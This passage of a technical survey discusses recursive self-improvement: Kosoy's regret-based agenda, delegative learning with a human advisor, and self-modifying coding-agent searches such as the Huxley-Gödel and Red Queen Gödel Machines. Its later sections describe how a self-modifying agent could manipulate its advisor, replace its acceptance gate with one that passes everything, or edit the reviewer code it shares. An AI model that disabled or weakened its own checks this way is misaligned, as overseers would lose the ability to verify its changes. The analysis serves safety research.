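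Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The starting program wrote every program equally often, and each of the others could write between 10 and 100 randomly chosen programs. The expected number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, whereas guessing at random from a million programs would take about a million attempts. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the agent found the target every time.

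The logarithmic growth appears in these simulations but isn't proved. It also depends on having the scores, and Wang acknowledges that calculating them takes longer than checking every program to find the target. The random links probably helped too, since any two points in a random network are usually only a few links apart. Programs that mostly write slight variations of themselves could be much further from the target. Wang suggests scoring programs by giving them program-design tasks, but leaves open what happens when those scores are noisy or biased.

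### Regret

Vanessa Kosoy, whose optimal polynomial-time estimators give the best estimates available within a computing limit, has approached the problem through learning theory. In 2018 Kosoy set out a research programme called the *learning-theoretic agenda*, which seeks guarantees for agents that act in an environment they don't fully know. The usual guarantee is a limit on *regret*:

regret after T steps = (expected total utility if the agent had known the environment from the start) − (expected total utility it actually gets)

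Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a theorem limits regret after T steps to 10√T. After 100 steps the limit is 100, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 100 by then anyway. After 10,000 steps the limit is 1,000, or 0.1 per step, and after a million steps it is 0.01 per step. Whenever regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does almost as well as if it had known the environment all along.

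A regret bound can hold for every environment in some class, or it can limit the average regret across environments, weighted by a prior that gives each one a probability. This average is called *Bayesian regret*. Kosoy points out that limiting Bayesian regret with a feasible amount of computing is effectively a problem in average-case complexity, since the agent can perform poorly in some environments if the prior gives them little weight. The 2018 agenda introduces average-case complexity for this reason, but doesn't use it in its short discussion of recursive self-improvement.

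### What the 2018 agenda proposes

In 2018, Kosoy called recursive self-improvement an intriguing idea with little rigorous support and gave it a low priority. Kosoy offered a few observations on how to study it, but no theorem about self-improving agents.

Kosoy expects the agent's first algorithm to run in polynomial time already, with a regret bound close to the best possible. But "polynomial time" ignores the differences between computers, so the gains from self-improvement might come from fitting the algorithm to the agent's own hardware. Running time would then be measured on that particular machine, and the agent would in effect be learning how its own computer works.

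Each gain in speed would help the agent find the next one sooner, but the process would have to stop at the best possible implementation. Suppose that implementation is 16 times faster than the first program, and the agent needs 100 days to double its speed for the first time. If every later doubling takes the same amount of computation, the agent reaches the limit after 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 187.5 days. If each doubling takes twice as much computation as the last, each takes 100 days, and the agent improves exponentially for 400 days and then stops. If each takes four times as much computation as the last, each also takes twice as long, and the agent needs 1,500 days to reach the limit. Kosoy asked whether any realistic conditions would produce a period of exponential improvement, and left the question open.

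*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models similar opposing effects in AI research as a whole. Stronger AI raises research productivity, but further progress gets harder, and each improvement takes time to feed back into research. Only part of the potential gain may remain after the next system is designed, tested, trained and deployed.

Kosoy's other observations concern safety. A *trap* is an action that permanently loses long-term value. Suppose an agent must choose between two irreversible rewrites and can't find out which is better. One earns 1 point per step forever, and the other earns nothing. Whatever rule the agent uses, it picks the wrong rewrite at least half the time in one of the two cases. Its expected regret over T steps in that case is at least T/2, so no rule can make regret grow more slowly than T in both cases.

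Kosoy's proposed remedy is *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can hand control to a human advisor and learn from the advisor which actions are safe. An agent using this method to modify itself would at first only suggest changes, explaining each in ordinary language, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. To discourage manipulation, the agent would choose each explanation from those the advisor might have written.

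Kosoy had already proved regret bounds for delegative reinforcement learning, assuming, among other things, that the advisor avoids traps and has some minimum probability of taking the best action. Those assumptions are much harder to justify for rewrites of a complex program than for everyday actions, because the advisor may not understand the rewrites.

Kosoy also suggested treating self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent, with one version in control at a time. A guarantee for games of this type would then apply to self-modification. If changes to the utility function count as traps, we might assume that the players cooperate fully.

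### Learning by running programs

In 2023 Kosoy updated the agenda and described *metacognitive agents*, which can run any program and observe its output, as well as act on the world and observe it. They learn about programs from these outputs, much as other agents learn about their surroundings, and can use what they learn to plan.

For example, suppose an agent can calculate how likely each observation is after any sequence of actions, but would take far too long to find the best plan. It runs its own predictions for many sequences and notices a simple rule that picks out actions that do no lasting harm. It can then plan using only those actions. In a later note, Kosoy sketches an agent of this kind. Whenever its current beliefs contain a simple pattern it can use, the agent finds the pattern and benefits from it. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where there is no such pattern.

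The agent can experiment freely with programs only if running them is safe. Kosoy assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. The assumption fails for some programs, such as code that exploits a fault in the hardware. Kosoy suggests that randomly varying the exact code might reduce this risk. The assumption covers only running a program to see its output, so installing a program as the agent's own replacement can still be a trap.

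Kosoy defines regret for such an agent using the agent's hypotheses about programs. This sets a standard of comparison between a rival that knows the output of every program, which would be impossible to match, and one that can't run programs at all, which would be too easy to match.

Kosoy's formal version of recursive self-improvement, *recursive metalearning*, builds on this. Each hypothesis about what programs do comes with a prior over more detailed hypotheses, which guides what the agent should consider next if the hypothesis is true. A program represents this prior, so the agent can also have beliefs about the prior itself. An agent is recursively metalearning if it meets two conditions:

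- It has a good enough regret bound for every hypothesis in its class.
- For each hypothesis, the class also contains a "metahypothesis" that refers to the prior through the program representing it, and is not much more complex than the original hypothesis.

If a hypothesis is true, the agent should learn both it and how to use it to learn more. A fixed-point theorem ensures that a hypothesis can include the claim "the belief that this program represents is true" without stating the belief in full. The note defines this kind of agent but doesn't construct one.

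The claims behind these proposals have very different levels of support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No agent can keep regret growing more slowly than T in every computable environment | Proved, using traps |
| Agents can efficiently learn environments with few states and no traps | Proved |
| An advisor can keep regret low despite traps | Proved under strong assumptions about the advisor |
| An agent can efficiently learn a simple machine by running it and getting counterexamples to wrong guesses | Proved for finite automata |
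| Simple patterns in its own predictions let an agent plan around traps | Sketched; Kosoy thinks an efficient method probably exists |
| An efficient agent can achieve recursive metalearning | Hoped for |

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Working systems have to estimate a program's future productivity without knowing the scores that Wang's simulations used. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested a way to do this for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software. A coding agent can also edit its own code, changing its instructions, tools and control logic but not the language model.

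The search begins with one agent and builds a tree of its descendants. At each step, it either has an agent write a modified copy of itself or tests an existing agent on one more task. When the budget runs out, it returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate.

Earlier systems assumed that the agents with the best test scores would also have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues instead define an agent's *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The CMP of an agent a is

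CMP(a) = E[ U(the agent selected from a's clade when the search ends) ]

where U is the average success rate on the tasks. In the example with programs A and B, if each rewrite attempt uses one unit of the budget, A has the higher CMP with ten attempts left and B has the higher CMP with 20. With no attempts left, CMP is just the program's own success rate.

Theorem 1 states that an agent that knew the true CMP could do exactly what a Gödel machine would do, under these assumptions:

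- Only the final agent's success rate matters, so nothing the agent earns or loses along the way counts.
- Every test is repeatable, with no effect from earlier tests.
- The Gödel machine knows the utility function completely, and its proofs cost nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In the proof, a machine must choose between a parent and its child with a given budget left. Under these assumptions, the CMP of each option is the expected final result of choosing it and then making the best possible choices from there. The machine should therefore accept the child if its CMP is higher and otherwise keep the parent.

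The theorem nearly restates the definition, because anyone who knew the true CMP would already know which choice leads to the better final agent. It also removes the largest obstacle to building a Gödel machine, the computation needed to find proofs. The theorem doesn't cover the estimate of CMP that the working system uses.

That estimate is the share of tests passed across all the agents in a clade. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests, and its two children pass 20 and 22 of 50. Agent B passes 25 of 50, and its children pass 32 and 33. A itself scores higher than B, but its clade has passed only 48% of its tests, compared with 60% for B's clade. The search is therefore more likely to choose B to make the next modification.

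The search makes this choice by *Thompson sampling*, so it doesn't always pick the agent with the best results so far. For each agent, it draws a random value from the range that is plausible given the test results, then picks the agent with the highest value. Agents with few results have a wide range, so they can still be picked. The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results. Promising agents therefore get more tests and count for more in their clade's average.

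### Evidence for the mismatch

After each search ended, Wang and colleagues took every agent in the tree that had descendants, found the highest success rate among those descendants, and measured how well the search could have predicted it. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Method | What it uses to predict | Software tasks | Polyglot |
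|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its clade's pass rate | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The software tasks are 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which collects real problems from software projects, and Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the Huxley-Gödel Machine still has the highest correlation on both sets, but its lead on the software tasks is smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA.

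Wang and colleagues calculated the clade's pass rate without the agent's own results or the branch containing its best descendant, to avoid an unfair advantage. Some doubt remains because the search decides which agents get many descendants, and an agent with more descendants is more likely to have one that scores well by luck. The results do support the narrower claim that an agent's own score only weakly predicts how good its descendants will be.

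### The results of the search

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods from the same initial agent, which solved 40% of the 60 software tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for SICA, which had run into repeated errors less than halfway through. On Polyglot, the initial agent scored 20.3%, and the three methods reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. Partly because the Huxley-Gödel Machine can test and modify many agents at once, it used 517 hours of processor time on the software tasks, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

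The saving in processor time is large, but the success rates of 56.7% and 53.3% differ by only two tasks out of 60 (34 correct versus 32). A difference that small, from one comparison, is weak evidence that one search method is better than the other.

A longer search used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because the search chose its agents using these tasks, some of the gain could be specific to them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on 207 tasks from a related collection that the search hadn't used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same language model.

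The new agent therefore solved about 11 more of the unseen tasks than its ancestor and one more than SWE-agent. Whether the gain over its ancestor would pass the exact test for comparing two programs depends on how many tasks the ancestor solved and the new agent didn't. Eleven newly solved tasks with no such losses would pass easily, but 31 newly solved tasks with 20 losses would fail at the 5% level. Matching SWE-agent shows that the search can find a competitive design, and the result on unseen tasks suggests that at least some of the improvement is general. Neither result gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent's next change will make it worse.

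Some of the changes affected self-improvement directly. One agent rewrote its procedure so that a single instruction to modify itself led to several rounds of modification.

### Changing the improver and the test

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, introduced the family tree that the Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of different agents so that the search can explore many paths at once. An agent that scores poorly now can still become the ancestor of a good one. The machine chooses parents based on their own scores and how many children they already have.

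A coding agent that gets better at its tasks plausibly also gets better at modifying itself, because both involve editing code. An agent that grades mathematical proofs has no such connection between its task and self-modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to such cases by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes modifications, in one editable program. The program can then change how it generates later changes. The search still tests the task agents on particular tasks, so a higher score is evidence about those tasks and doesn't prove that the new meta agent is better at improving task agents.

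In all these systems, the test can stop progress once every good agent passes nearly all of it, because its scores no longer show which is best. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues address this by improving the evaluator along with the agents. "Red Queen" comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving to keep up with each other.

The evaluator stays fixed during each stage of the search, or *epoch*. At the end of an epoch, a new evaluator can replace it only if, by a cautious estimate, the new one is more accurate on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the search erases the old evaluator's scores and tests agents again. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, the new evaluator had almost no effect on the ranking. The epochs get longer as the search continues, because replacing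 the evaluator after every test would make the amount of retesting grow with the square of the budget.

The largest gain was in writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the new method's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator. The search that produced the best writer used about five times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search, but another writer reached 38.8% after a search with the new method that used nearly the same number of tokens as the fixed-evaluator search. The reviewers were all AI, and one came from the new method, so these results don't show that human scientists would find the papers better.

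The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. The best new prover scored an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by hand, but fewer of its proofs earned full marks (48.3% compared with 55%). On coding, the new method reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens.

*The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 paper from the University of Cambridge, describes this work as preliminary. Iacob and colleagues expect the gains to compound over longer searches as agents face stricter evaluators, but they haven't yet tested this at scale.

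### When guarantees add up

A guarantee for one change can become a guarantee for many. Suppose p₀ is the original program and p_k is the program after k accepted changes. If each change raises the score J by at least ε, except with probability α_k, then adding the gains together gives

J(p_n) ≥ J(p₀) + nε

with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_n). This short argument relies on several conditions, and a different step fails without each.

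**The score must stay the same.** We can add the gains only if every round uses the same J, and so the same task distribution, time measure and utility function. Suppose the agent's tasks are of two types, and its programs have these success rates:

| Program | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| After one change | 80% | 20% |
| After two changes | 30% | 30% |

In the first round, 90% of tasks are of type X, so the change raises the average from 60% to 74%. Then the mix reverses, and 90% of tasks are of type Y. The second change raises the average from 26% to 30%. Both decisions are correct when the agent makes them, but the final program is half as good as the original on every type of task.

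Replacing the evaluator can have the same effect as changing the tasks. Iacob and colleagues claim convergence guarantees only within each epoch, and these don't combine into a guarantee for the whole search. Their archive offers some protection because it keeps old agents, which can be retested with the new evaluator. An agent that stores its original program can likewise compare it with the latest one, which would reveal the loss in the example immediately.

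The argument guarantees improvement only in J, the score that the gate measures, and J can be the wrong score even if its definition never changes. For example, a time-limited score can rise while the agent loses the ability to solve tasks that take longer.

**Every test must remain valid after the earlier ones.** As in a Statistical Gödel Machine, the limit α_k must hold whatever the proposer has learned, and the error budget must cover every decision. If the search has already used the test tasks, the test results don't support the inequality for that round, even if every earlier change was a real improvement. In the long search by Wang and colleagues, the scores on the 500 search tasks have this weakness, but the final test avoids it by using 207 unseen tasks.

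For a gate that uses proofs, the corresponding condition is that the axioms remain true. If one becomes false, as happened when the warehouse took on its new supplier, no later proof that relies on it can justify a change.

**The successor must keep the gate.** Suppose a candidate solves 2% more tasks than the incumbent but replaces the gate with one that accepts everything. A test of task performance correctly shows an improvement, so the agent installs the candidate. The guarantee holds for that round but not for the next, because the gate that would have checked the next candidate is gone.

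A Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping its gate outside the code the agent can change. A proof-based agent that tries to replace its gate, however, faces the Löbian obstacle. Iacob and colleagues found that about nine in ten accepted edits in their coding search changed code that the coder and reviewer shared. An edit meant to improve one can therefore easily change the other, which is a good reason to score agents with a frozen copy of the reviewer.

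### A guarantee that improvement will continue

Even if all these conditions hold, the argument only adds up the gains from accepted changes. It doesn't show that the agent will find another acceptable change, or that later gains will be larger or come sooner. Requiring a minimum gain each time, as in the two-gate rule, also limits how many changes the agent can accept.

A guarantee of faster improvement would require a proof that the candidate's descendants will be better than the incumbent's. This guarantee would sometimes conflict with a guarantee that J rises at every step, because replacing A with B in the first example lowers the task score before raising it.

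Testing productivity would also take far more computation than testing task scores. To compare task scores, the gate runs each program on a sample of tasks. To compare productivity, it has to run a series of self-modifications from each program just to get one observation, and repeat this many times. If the gate needed 2,400 paired observations, as in the earlier test of two programs, and each run took 517 processor hours, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search on 60 tasks did, a single decision would take about 2.5 million processor hours. The clade's pass rate needs almost no extra computation because it reuses tests from the search, but Theorem 1 doesn't limit how far it can be from the true CMP.
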